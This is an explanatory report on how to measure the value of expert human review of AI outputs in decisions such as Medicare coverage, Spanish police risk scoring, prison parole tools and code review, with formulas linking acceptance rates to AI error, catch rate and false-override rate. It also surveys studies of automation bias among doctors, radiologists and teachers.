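# Expert review of AI outputs in high-stakes decisions: how much of it can be removed

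## What expert review is meant to do, and how to describe it in numbers

Expert review of AI outputs means that a qualified person checks what an AI system has produced and decides whether to accept it. For example, a radiologist reads a scan that software has already read, or a nurse at an insurer checks a recommendation to refuse cover. A lawyer might check a drafted clause, and a benefits officer a finding of fraud. Lawmakers and software companies often call this person the "human in the loop".

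Expert review is slow and expensive, and as AI systems improve, the organisations that pay for it want to know how much of it they can drop. They often rely on the acceptance rate, which is the share of reviewed outputs that experts leave unchanged. A high rate doesn't necessarily mean the outputs were correct, because experts also leave an output unchanged when they overlook an error in it. Measuring what review adds requires a few more quantities and a clear idea of what the reviewer is meant to do.

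### The path of a single output

Expert review follows much the same steps everywhere. The AI system produces an output, such as a diagnosis or a payment amount. A routing rule either sends that output to a person or releases it without review. The person accepts the output or overrides it, which means changing or rejecting it. The decision then takes effect, for example when the letter goes out or the pharmacy fills the prescription.

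A pilot in Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, shows how much depends on the rule for routing cases to experts. Since January 2026, private companies in six states have used AI to help judge whether Medicare should cover certain procedures. The *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, describes the process. A doctor sends in a request with the patient's records. The company confirms that the procedure, the patient and the doctor fall under the pilot, then uses "enhanced technology" and its clinicians to compare the records with Medicare's coverage criteria. If the request meets the criteria, the doctor receives a provisional approval, valid for 120 days. If it seems not to meet them, a clinician must review it and confirm this before the company can refuse it. The answer should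 normally arrive within three days. A doctor who disagrees can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to speak to a clinician with the relevant expertise. The doctor can also treat the patient anyway and appeal after the claim is denied.

The guide prescribes confirmation by a clinician for refusals but not for approvals, so a wrongful approval may never reach a clinician. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, argues more generally that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, however competent the reviewers are.

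CMS presents the clinician's check as a safeguard against improper denials. The pilot needs one because the contractors earn a share of the savings when a request does not end in a paid claim. Yet *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) reports that within the first three months CMS wrote to four of the six contractors about backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of denials that it questioned. Requiring a clinician to review every denial does not establish how many improper denials the review prevents.

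### What the reviewer is there for

In *Humans in the Loop*, the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) complain that policymakers who require a human reviewer rarely say what they want the reviewer to do, which makes it impossible to tell whether the requirement has worked. They list nine possible roles. Some of these, such as slowing a process down, preserving jobs or respecting the dignity of the person concerned, can't be measured by counting errors. Three of the roles matter most to anyone thinking of removing a reviewer, along with a fourth, measurement, which is not on their list.

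The obvious purpose of expert review is to correct errors. In an example from Crootof, Kaminski and Price, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud and begin taking money from their wages and tax refunds, with no human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of the system's fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% where a human reviewer had taken part. The two figures describe different sets of cases, so the gap between them doesn't measure how many errors the reviewers caught, and 44% is still a very high error rate. Michigan later agreed to involve a person in every fraud determination.

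A reviewer may also supply information that the system never had. Suppose software estimates the risk of an operation assuming that the surgeon can give a blood transfusion. The estimate is useless for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, and a doctor who knows the patient will disregard it. Whether the software made an error depends on the reference standard, the best available finding of what the right answer was. Anyone counting errors first has to decide what information that standard includes. The doctor's decision counts as correcting an error if the standard includes everything known about the patient, but as replacing a correct output with a wrong one if it includes only the data the software received.

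Expert review also affects who is held responsible for a decision. A reviewer with the power, information and time to make the final decision can fairly answer for it. Organisations also give this role to people who have none of these things. Such a person becomes what the researcher M.C. Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", absorbing blame that would otherwise fall on the designers or buyers of the system. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer cannot in practice exercise independent judgment. In *Humanwashing* (2026), Wilson, Swana and colleagues object that writers use "human in the loop" to imply safety without examining what the human does. A reviewer who catches no errors can still be held liable. A low error rate therefore does not, by itself, settle who should answer for the errors that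 remain.

The last purpose of review is measurement. Arguments for cutting review depend on it, since the acceptance rate is a by-product of review. Measurement conflicts with error correction over which outputs to check. Reviewers correct the most errors by checking the outputs most likely to be wrong, but estimating how often the system is wrong requires checking a representative sample, including routine cases, and recording the results. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, recommends that the workflow record each reviewer's action with its time, a reason code and any later correction. A hospital that ends review without replacing these records also loses the means to tell whether ending it was safe.

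### Before and after the decision takes effect

Pre-release review must finish before the output takes effect, so it can still prevent harm, while retrospective review comes afterwards. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, draw the same distinction by whether a person can intervene before that particular output takes effect, regardless of how much time has passed. A benefits office that holds the day's decisions overnight and releases them after a batch check is doing pre-release review. An office that pays at once and checks the log on Friday is reviewing retrospectively, and on Baum and Laux's account its corrections affect only the system's later behaviour. In practice the office might recover an overpayment, but some outcomes, such as a surgical operation, cannot be reversed.

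In the Medicare pilot, the same check can be pre-release review for the payment but come too late to affect the patient's treatment. This happens when a doctor treats the patient without asking for approval in advance. A Medicare contractor then holds the claim until the company has reviewed it.

Baum and Laux also distinguish a gate, where nothing happens until the person approves, from a switch, where the output goes ahead unless the person steps in, for instance by vetoing it within a short period. When reviewers fall behind, a gate creates a queue, while a switch lets errors through.

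An audit sample is a set of outputs drawn at random to estimate an error rate. They can be checked before or after release. Because the selection is random, the sample tends to resemble the whole. The checking has to be more careful than routine review, because an auditor who misses errors will underestimate the error rate. Even a careful reference standard can be wrong. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested AI models on financial documents and found a mistake in one of his own answer keys. Two models had lost marks for correct answers, and a third had looked perfect because it made the same mistake as the key.

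### The quantities and the formula

Four rates describe a review process:

- the AI error rate, **e**: the share of AI outputs that are wrong before any review;
- the review share, **r**: the share of all outputs that a person checks;
- the catch rate, **c**: the share of wrong outputs shown to a reviewer that the reviewer corrects;
- the false override rate, **f**: the share of correct outputs shown to a reviewer that the reviewer wrongly changes.

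The result of interest is the residual error rate, the share of final decisions that are wrong after whatever review took place. Suppose the organisation picks the outputs for review at random, so that errors are as common among the reviewed outputs as among the rest. Wrong decisions then come from three places. Outputs that nobody checks contribute (1 − r)e. Errors that a reviewer sees and misses contribute re(1 − c). Correct outputs that a reviewer spoils contribute r(1 − e)f. Adding these up and collecting terms gives

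residual error rate = e(1 − rc) + (1 − e)rf

If 5% of 10,000 outputs are wrong, there are 500 wrong outputs and 9,500 correct ones. Suppose reviewers check every output, correct 60% of the wrong ones and spoil 1% of the correct ones. They correct 300 errors, miss 200 and introduce 95 new ones, leaving 295 wrong decisions in total.

If reviewers check a random 30% of the outputs, they see 3,000, of which 150 are wrong. They correct 90 of those, miss 60, and introduce errors into about 28 correct outputs. Another 350 errors go out among the 7,000 unchecked outputs.

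| | Errors nobody checked | Errors reviewers missed | Correct outputs spoiled | Wrong decisions | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 500 | 0 | 0 | 500 | 5.0% |
| Random 30% | 350 | 60 | about 28 | about 438 | 4.4% |
| Full review | 0 | 200 | 95 | 295 | 2.95% |

Full review takes 10,000 checks to remove a net 205 errors, or about 49 checks per error. Reviewing a random 30% of outputs gives the same yield per check because the sample has the same mix of riskier and safer outputs. Only a routing rule that selects the riskier outputs can do better.

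Each randomly chosen check reduces the expected number of errors by ec − (1 − e)f, the errors corrected minus the errors introduced. *Who Should Verify?* (2026) derives a gain of the same form for a producer of answers and a reviewer. It warns that when the reviewer's answer always prevails, the calculation should use the reviewer's error rate after reading the original answer, which may differ from their error rate working alone. The same applies to human experts, so a specialist's examination record does not supply c and f.

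### What the formula takes for granted

The calculation assumes that every caught error is properly corrected. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework that grew out of a research seminar on human oversight, divides error detection into noticing that something is wrong and deciding to override. The reviewer then still has to find the right answer. If reviewers in the example overrode 60% of the wrong outputs but only 80% of those replacements were right, the true catch rate would be 48%, and full review would leave 355 wrong decisions instead of 295.

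*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of the US food assistance programme, models this last step separately. The AI flags likely payment errors and a person tries to correct them, which takes review time even when the correction fails. With AI detection fixed at 80%, 17 simulated jurisdictions were on target under AI-only review when people corrected 60% of the real errors flagged to them, and 21 were on target when people corrected all of them. Adding ordinary review of unflagged cases raised those numbers to 24 and 27.

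Other models leave out reviewer error. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) explicitly assumes, for simplicity, that reviewers always produce the correct label, which amounts to setting c at 100% and f at zero. On that assumption, full review of the 10,000 outputs would leave no errors, and review of a random 30% would leave 350. An organisation that planned on those figures would underestimate the remaining errors by 295 with full review and by about 88 with 30% review.

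The formula also counts every false override as a new error, although a doctor who replaces one acceptable drug with another does no harm. It keeps c and f constant regardless of workload. It leaves out cases that a reviewer passes on to someone else undecided, which Lonkar records as a separate outcome. It also gives every error equal weight, although paying 12,500 instead of 1,250 is plainly more serious than misreading a letter in a paragraph of text. It makes sense to run the calculation separately for serious errors, with their own values of e and c.

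### Which of these numbers anyone knows

The review share is easy to measure because an organisation can read it from its own records. Working out how large it needs to be is harder, and accuracy alone is not enough to do so. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents on clinical audits and found two with almost equal accuracy, 72.8% and 72.5%. To meet the same reliability target, the first needed human review of 39.2% of cases and the second 29.6%.

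Ordinary review records do not contain the AI error rate (e), the catch rate (c) or the false override rate (f). All three depend on whether the output was right, and a log records only that a reviewer accepted it. Lonkar proposes that organisations report how often reviewers accept errors and how often they spoil correct outputs, but notes that measuring this requires a study of the reviewers themselves. Such studies exist, but *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes a field that consists mostly of conceptual work and controlled experiments on artificial checking tasks, with research on real settings only beginning. An organisation that wants to cut review therefore usually knows only r and its acceptance rate. Can it calculate e, c and f from those, and if not, what would it have to measure?

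## What an acceptance rate shows and what it hides

An organisation can't work out e, c and f from its review share and acceptance rate. The acceptance rate depends on both the AI and the reviewers, so a good system with attentive reviewers can have the same rate as a poor system with careless ones.

### How the rate is made up

Reviewers accept the correct outputs that they rightly leave alone, which make up (1 − e)(1 − f) of everything they see. They also accept the wrong outputs whose errors they miss, which make up e(1 − c). The acceptance rate, A, is the sum:

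A = (1 − e)(1 − f) + e(1 − c)

When reviewers check all 10,000 outputs in the running example, they accept 9,405 of the 9,500 correct ones and 200 of the 500 wrong ones, a total of 9,605, or 96.05%. The AI's error rate is 5%, not the 3.95% that reviewers overrode, because 95 of the 395 overrides replaced a correct output and the 200 errors that reviewers missed count as acceptances.

If the reviewers get busier and their catch rate falls from 60% to 20%, they accept 400 wrong outputs instead of 200, and the acceptance rate rises to 98.05%. Wrong final decisions rise from 295 to 495, almost as many as with no review at all. A manager who watches only the acceptance rate will think the AI has improved. The rate would have risen by the same amount if the reviewers had stayed as good as before and the AI's error rate had fallen from 5% to about 1.6%.

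### Working backwards from the rate

Rearranging the formula gives the AI error rate:

e = (1 − A − f) / (c − f)

The table keeps the acceptance rate at 96.05% and varies the assumptions about the reviewers.

| Catch rate (c) | False override rate (f) | Implied AI error rate (e) | Wrong final decisions in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 3.3% | 130 |
| 60% | 1% | 5.0% | 295 |
| 60% | 3% | 1.7% | 362 |
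| 20% | 1% | 15.5% | 1,327 |

If the false override rate is 3%, the AI makes only about 167 errors, and review more than doubles the number of wrong decisions. If c equals f, reviewers override wrong and correct outputs at the same rate. The acceptance rate then doesn't depend on how many errors the AI makes, so the formula divides by zero.

The formula therefore needs separate measurements of c and f. To measure them on real cases, someone has to establish which outputs were right, and doing that for a random sample gives e directly, without the formula. The formula is more useful when an organisation mixes seeded errors and known correct cases into the work, because the organisation can then measure c and f without first knowing e.

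Even an organisation that knows the AI's error rate can't tell from the acceptance rate whether review helps. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues give an example in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (2024) of an AI that makes ten yes-or-no recommendations, seven of them right, and a person who follows seven. If the person follows exactly the right ones, all ten final decisions are right. If the person instead overrides three correct recommendations, only four final decisions are right. For yes-or-no decisions with the running example's 5% error rate and 395 overrides, their formula gives a range of 105 to 895 wrong final decisions. A reviewer who overrode 395 outputs at random would leave about 855 wrong decisions.

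### Two rates of 95% from Spain

Spanish police use VioGén to estimate the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again after she has reported him. An officer fills in a questionnaire, and the software assigns one of five risk levels, each with its own protection measures. VioGén uses statistical scoring rather than machine learning, but the officer is in much the same position as someone reviewing an AI output.

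*The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, cites a 2014 thesis by Zurita Bayona for the figure that 95% of scores were left unaltered. Spanish officials gave about the same figure in *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a New York Times investigation published in The Star. Eticas also writes that 95% of police officers chose not to alter the score, which is a share of officers rather than of scores. If 95% of officers never altered a score and the rest altered only some of theirs, the share of unaltered scores would be above 95%.

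The 95% figure is quoted without the number of assessments behind it. The best available count is in *Integral Monitoring System in Cases of Gender Violence*, by González Álvarez, López Ossorio and colleagues, which reports 3,304,549 assessments between July 2007 and July 2018. Of these, 709,429 were first assessments and the rest were follow-ups. Officers might well alter the two at different rates, and a 2014 thesis can't describe assessments made after it. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) also reports that the government announced a major overhaul in January 2025, so the figure describes an earlier version of the system.

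The rules also raise the acceptance rate. Martínez Cristóbal (2026), in *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano*, notes that officers may raise a score but not lower it. An officer who thinks a score is too high has to leave it, and the log records an acceptance. To raise a score, an officer must write an additional report justifying the change. Martínez Cristóbal adds that officials who wrongly overrule an algorithm take the blame alone, whereas if they follow it and it is wrong, their superiors treat the mistake as a failure of the protocol.

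Many review tools create a similar imbalance by letting reviewers accept with one click but requiring a written reason to reject. Suppose the reviewers in the running example still notice 60% of errors but accept a third of the errors they notice to avoid writing a reason. Their catch rate drops to 40% and the acceptance rate rises to 97.05%, even though their judgement hasn't changed. Requiring a reason may prevent some careless overrides, but it makes acceptance rates hard to compare across tools.

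An acceptance rate doesn't measure outcomes, so what happened to the women afterwards is better evidence about the scores, though it also needs careful interpretation. The Interior Ministry told the New York Times that about 8% of women whom VioGén rated at negligible risk, and 14% of those at low risk, later reported further harm. The scores estimate probability, so some harm among these women doesn't prove that the scores were wrong. A judicial review of 98 killings found that VioGén had rated 55 of the victims at negligible or low risk. That review covered only women who died, so it can't establish the error rate for low scores in general. It also doesn't show that a more sceptical officer would have raised those 55 scores.

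Prisons in Catalonia have used a comparable tool, RisCanvi, since 2009. It estimates the risk that an inmate will reoffend, break the terms of a sentence, or harm themselves or others in prison, and staff use it when they consider parole and temporary leave. Jordi Camps, a Catalan justice official, said in AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* that staff called validators reach the same result as the algorithm in at least 95% of cases. He did not give the number of cases. About 100 of the tool's 750 daily users were validators. Eticas' *Automating (In)Justice* reports that staff changed the algorithm's result in under 5% of cases. Gemma Galdon Clavell, the head of Eticas, told Euronews (2024) that nobody measures how staff handle the algorithm's suggestions.

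RisCanvi, at least, has measured error rates to compare with the 95%. *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit by the data company Dribia, compared the algorithm's ratings with what inmates later did. The full version of the tool had rated as high risk only 28% of the inmates who went on to reoffend violently, and about 10% of those who did not. Dribia counted a medium rating as a miss, although such a rating may still have led staff to take precautions. The audit also found that RisCanvi ranked inmates by risk about as well as comparable tools abroad.

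A reviewer can accept nearly all of a tool's ratings even when the tool misses many of the cases it is meant to catch. Dribia puts the frequency of the incidents RisCanvi predicts at around 5%. A tool that never rated anyone as high risk would be right about 95% of the time, and a validator who approved all its ratings would look just as reliable. The acceptance rate mostly reflects routine cases, but the main reason to have a reviewer is usually the rare ones.

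### Agreement after seeing the answer

Police officers and prison validators see the software's result before they decide whether they agree with it. In an experiment with a machine-learning version of RisCanvi, participants first estimated how likely a released prisoner was to return to prison, then saw the algorithm's estimate and could revise their own. Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024) report the experiment in *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*. The participants included members of the public, data scientists and professionals who use RisCanvi at work.

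Participants moved towards the algorithm's estimate and their predictions became slightly more accurate, so the influence was useful here. But the estimate partly caused their agreement after the revision, so that agreement was not independent evidence that the estimate was right. If the researchers had recorded only the final answers, they could not have told how much participants already agreed with the algorithm before seeing its estimate.

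Most workplaces record only the final answer. *Human Oversight* (2025), a paper from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), lists several wrong assumptions about oversight, including that automation does not influence human judgement. An organisation can ask experts for an opinion before they see the AI's answer, but Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people may cling to that first opinion after the AI has given them good reason to change their minds. Having a different person give the first opinion avoids this, though it takes a second expert's time.

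### When experts disagree with each other

Deference makes an AI look better than it is, but disagreement among experts can make it look worse. If the AI were always right, e would be zero and the acceptance rate would be 1 − f. Even a perfect system could therefore have a low acceptance rate if its reviewers often rejected good work.

A test of AI-written software measured this ceiling. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes enter a project, reviewed 296 AI-written patches from three open-source projects and 47 patches written by people, without being told which were which. Maintainers had already accepted all 47 human patches into the real projects, but the reviewers accepted only 68% of them.

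METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, treated 68% as the human baseline and divided the AI's results by it. An AI whose patches were accepted 34% of the time would get an adjusted score of 50%. The baseline is uncertain because it is based on only 47 patches. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 80%, so that adjusted score could be anywhere from 43% to 63%. Some of the rejections may also have been fair, since projects change their standards over time. The reviewers also lacked some of their usual automated checks, though they may have recognised a few of the human patches.

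Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that had passed the automated tests. The AI systems dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so this is little evidence of what current systems can do. The human baseline is worth copying, and the 95% rates from Spain lack one. Agreeing with the software 95% of the time would suggest deference if two officers who independently assessed the same woman chose the same risk level only 80% of the time, but not if they did so 97% of the time.

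METR also asked maintainers why they rejected a patch. Their reasons ranged from untidy code to breaking other parts of the program or failing to solve the problem. The share of patches that maintainers accepted barely rose from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus. But many of the newer model's patches failed only on code quality, whereas the older model's had failed the automated tests. The acceptance rate doesn't show most of that progress because it counts every rejection equally.

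An acceptance rate can also hide whether reviewers missed the most dangerous errors. Suppose 20 of the 500 errors in the running example could kill a patient and the other 480 are minor wording mistakes. If reviewers correct 300 errors, the acceptance rate is 96.05% whether those 300 include all 20 dangerous errors or none of them.

### What the AI never put forward

In every case so far, the AI has produced an output for someone to accept or reject. Many AI systems instead search a large collection and pass on only what they select, such as relevant documents in a lawsuit or suspicious marks on a scan. An expert who sees only the selected items can't judge the ones the AI left out.

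*Multi-Agent Screening* (Chang and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which three AI reviewers read 1,000 conference submissions and send 200 to human experts, who accept 120, an acceptance rate of 60%. The organisers also want to know the AI's recall, the share of all acceptable papers that it found, but this depends on the 800 papers no expert has read. The experts' decisions on the 200 papers are consistent with any recall from 13%, if all 800 are acceptable (120 out of 920), to 100%, if none are (120 out of 120).

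Records of which AI reviewer chose which paper can narrow the range. Of the 120 accepted papers, each reviewer alone had chosen 30, each pair had chosen 6 that the third missed, and all three had chosen 12. Among the good papers that the third reviewer missed, the first reviewer found 36, and the second found 6 of those, or one in six. The second reviewer also found 36 in total, so if it found one in six of all the good papers that the third missed, there are 216 of them. The first two reviewers found 66 of these between them, which leaves 150 that no reviewer found. Recall would then be 120 out of 270, or 44%.

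This estimate is an upper limit on recall if a good paper found by one reviewer is at least as likely as other good papers to be found by another. That is plausible when some good papers are easier to spot than others, but it can fail when the reviewers specialise in different subjects. Agreement among the AI reviewers can't replace the missing judgements, because similar models may make the same mistakes.

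The remedy is to have experts read some of the rejected papers. Chang and Zhang calculate that reading a random 192 of the 800 would be enough to estimate the number of good papers missed to within 50, with 95% confidence. METR did a small check of this kind by giving maintainers 31 AI patches that had failed the automated tests. The patches covered 27 software problems, and the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one of them.

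The Medicare pilot has the same gap, since only refusals need a clinician's confirmation.

### From the demonstration to daily use

Organisations often first calculate an acceptance rate during a trial, when the cases may be easier than later ones. Suppose 2% of outputs are wrong in a trial with the same reviewers as in the running example, which gives an acceptance rate of 97.82%. In daily use, the AI error rate rises to 5% and a heavier workload cuts the catch rate to about 25%. The acceptance rate stays at about 97.8%, but wrong final decisions rise from 178 to about 470 in every 10,000.

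Ahuja tested 72 combinations of task, AI model and tool set-up on financial documents to measure how much a demonstration can make a system look better than it is. He scored most of them against answer keys, so those scores don't depend on how strict a human reviewer was. To pass as a demonstration, a combination needed one entirely correct run on one case, and 57 of the 72 passed. Only 32 met his standard for production, which required 99% accuracy across all cases and repeats, identical answers to identical inputs, citations that appeared in the source, and confidence ratings that helped separate right answers from wrong ones.

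Part of the drop comes from the stricter requirements. Of the 25 combinations that passed only the demonstration, three met the accuracy standard but failed on something else. The other 22 fell short on accuracy, which a single run can't measure. For example, one model had to decide whether an account's closing balance matched its transactions and, if not, by how much they differed. It did little better than chance on the yes-or-no question and got the amount right far less often. A demonstration with one yes-or-no case would make such a model look competent about half the time.

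A trial on old cases can also mislead because the AI may have seen the answers. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original human fix, or details of the problem, for some tasks in the benchmark that METR used. Reviewers may be right to accept a memorised answer, but their acceptance is poor evidence of how the system will handle a new problem.

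### What to report beside the rate

An acceptance rate should come with the number of cases, the rule used to select them, and a definition of "accepted", including whether outputs with minor edits count. The same applies to the 91% and 97% rates from Utah's prescription renewals. Even with these details, readers can't tell how many errors the reviewers missed. The organisation needs a blind second reading to find that out.

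In a blind second reading, another expert decides a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's output or the first reviewer's decision. The sample has to include accepted outputs, since that is where the missed errors are. Where the two experts disagree, someone must determine the right answer. In a random 1,000 of the 10,000 outputs, the organisation would expect to find about 50 errors, of which the first reviewers had corrected 30 and accepted 20. It would also expect to find that they had wrongly changed nine or ten of the 950 correct outputs. This sample gives estimates of e, c and f, although with only 50 errors the estimate of the catch rate will be rough.

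An acceptance rate is easier to interpret alongside a human baseline. The organisation can mix work by qualified people in with the AI's outputs, hide the source, and compare how often reviewers accept each. If reviewers accept 90% of the AI's letters and 91% of their colleagues' letters, the 10% of AI letters they don't accept may have more to do with the reviewers' tastes than with the AI. The comparison is fair only if both sets of work cover cases of similar difficulty.

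Errors should be counted separately by severity. A hospital might use separate rows for overrides that fix spelling, add a missing detail or correct a dangerous dose, and sort the errors that the blind reading found in accepted outputs the same way. The categories have to be set before the review starts, or people will be tempted to call an error minor once they know who made it.

Time per case helps to show whether a review could have happened. The spread matters more than the average, because a mean of two minutes could come from reviewers who spend two minutes on every case or from reviewers who approve half the cases in five seconds and spend almost four minutes on the rest. Quick approval can be reasonable for a simple case, but not when the file takes ten minutes to read. The insurer Cigna's rapid denials raise the same concern. METR recorded how long each review took and asked maintainers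 how long they would have needed to write the patch themselves. An organisation with both figures can see how much expert time the AI saves when experts still review every output.

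## How many AI errors reviewers catch

A blind second reading of live cases turns up few errors, so researchers can measure a catch rate faster by deliberately giving experts wrong AI outputs and recording how many they correct. In most of these experiments, reviewers have corrected roughly a fifth to two-thirds of the errors.

### Doctors working with a failing AI

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 48 participants classify heart-sound recordings as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI that became less accurate over time. The researchers call the participants physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Participants had read beforehand that the AI was 96% accurate in tests. Each classified four blocks of ten recordings. The AI's advice was right on nine recordings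 in the first block, six in the second, five in the third and none in the fourth. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as a clue that something was wrong.

Half the participants saw the AI's advice before answering. The other half answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answer, so their first answers show how well people did unaided.

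With the AI's advice, participants were right 81% of the time in the first block and 58% in the last. In the two middle blocks, they were more accurate than the AI, which was right 60% and 50% of the time, but less accurate than people working without advice. Unaided accuracy did not fall significantly from block to block, so harder recordings can't explain the decline in accuracy with advice.

Every output in the last block was wrong, so the 58% is a catch rate. It is close to the 60% in the running example, but there were only two possible answers, so guessing would have caught half the errors. The first block gives a rough false override rate (the share of correct advice that participants rejected) of between 10% and 21%, compared with the 1% assumed in the running example. Participants scored 81% with advice that was 90% right, so they must have rejected about 10% of the correct advice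 if none of them caught the one error, and about 21% if all of them did.

Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had got worse. Another 12 said so when the researchers asked directly. Participants became less confident in their answers over the four blocks, even in those they gave without the AI, which were about as accurate as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that people doubted themselves instead of the AI, perhaps because of the 96% figure.

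Participants' experience made no difference to the result. The AI's performance declined much faster than a real system's probably would, and participants had no patient to examine. The last block also combined wrong advice with mismatched pictures, so the trial can't show how much each contributed.

### Messages, diagnoses and mammograms

Many reviewers check written drafts, which may be good apart from an error in one sentence. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes a 2025 simulation in which Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care doctors to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four of the drafts contained serious errors. One misspelt a drug name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one missed signs of a possible blood clot, and one treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis (a life-threatening complication of diabetes) as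 a stomach bug.

At most 35% of the doctors caught any given error, and only 25% caught the ketoacidosis error. One doctor caught all four errors. Between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft unedited, so at least a fifth edited it but left the error in. A log that counts every edited draft as an override would record these as successful reviews. Afterwards, 75% of the doctors said the drafts were safe to use.

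Reviewers trained in AI still miss some of its errors. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, all 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the group with error-free advice.

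If the faulty advice hurt the doctors' performance only in the three cases it concerned, they got about 62% of those cases right. That figure probably overstates how well they caught errors. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some of the right answers may have come from doctors who never saw the wrong advice. However, the trial had no group working without AI, so some of the gap between the groups may reflect one group's lack of good advice rather than harm from the bad advice.

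Research on mammography found the same weakness long before language models. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites a 2004 study in which experienced doctors failed to overrule wrong computer advice in 33% to 48% of cases. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

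*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, moderately experienced radiologists rated 24.8% correctly and very experienced ones 45.5%.

The table applies each catch rate to the 500 errors in the running example.

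| Task | Reviewers | Wrong outputs | Errors corrected | Errors missed out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart sounds, last block | 48 doctors and students | 10 of 10 | 58% | 208 |
| Patient messages | 20 primary care doctors | 4 of 18 | at most 35% for each error | at least 325 |
| Written cases | 22 doctors given faulty advice | 3 of 6 | about 62% (estimate) | about 190 |
| Mammograms | 27 radiologists | 12 of 50 | 20% to 46%, rising with experience | 273 to 401 |

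Reviewers do much better on some tasks. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people checked notes produced by speech recognition. Someone who dictated a note knows what it should contain, which probably makes the errors easier to see. *For the record* also warns that omissions may be particularly hard to spot, because the reader has to notice that something is missing.

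### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion when other evidence should have led to a different decision. Researchers first described it in aviation. Several things can cause it or look like it, and they need different remedies.

One reason reviewers miss AI errors is anchoring. They start from the AI's suggestion and tend to move too little from it. The suggestion can also change where they look. In an eye-tracking study covered in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, radiologists typically found 71% of cancers, but only 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that there was none. They also looked at those cancers less often and more briefly.

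AI suggestions can also lead reviewers to report problems that aren't there. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers with scans on which the AI had marked nonexistent aneurysms. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 both with and without it. Experience fully protected readers in this small study and partly protected them in the mammography study, but Schlicker and colleagues detected no protection with heart sounds, so an organisation can't assume that AI errors won't mislead its senior staff.

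People also anchor on what their colleagues tell them, so isolating the AI's effect requires an experiment that varies only the source. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10 and asked what mark it deserved. The teachers also saw a list of which of the five answers were correct. The fair mark was 8 for some teachers, making the 5 too harsh, and 2 for others, making it too lenient. The researchers randomly told each teacher that the 5 came from either a colleague or an AI grading system.

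When the mark of 5 was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague gave marks that were on average 1.39 points away from the fair one, compared with 1.59 points for teachers who thought it came from an AI. After adjustment for the teachers' characteristics, the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points, or 22%. When the 5 was too lenient, the label made no clear difference.

The label is only part of the problem. Even with the correct answers in front of them, teachers who thought a colleague had made the mistake still gave marks far from the fair one. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the label's effect to how competent teachers thought the grader was. The evidence for that explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself, because teachers answered the questions about competence only after marking, and they rated AI graders as less able than human ones whether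 the grader's marks were harsh or lenient.

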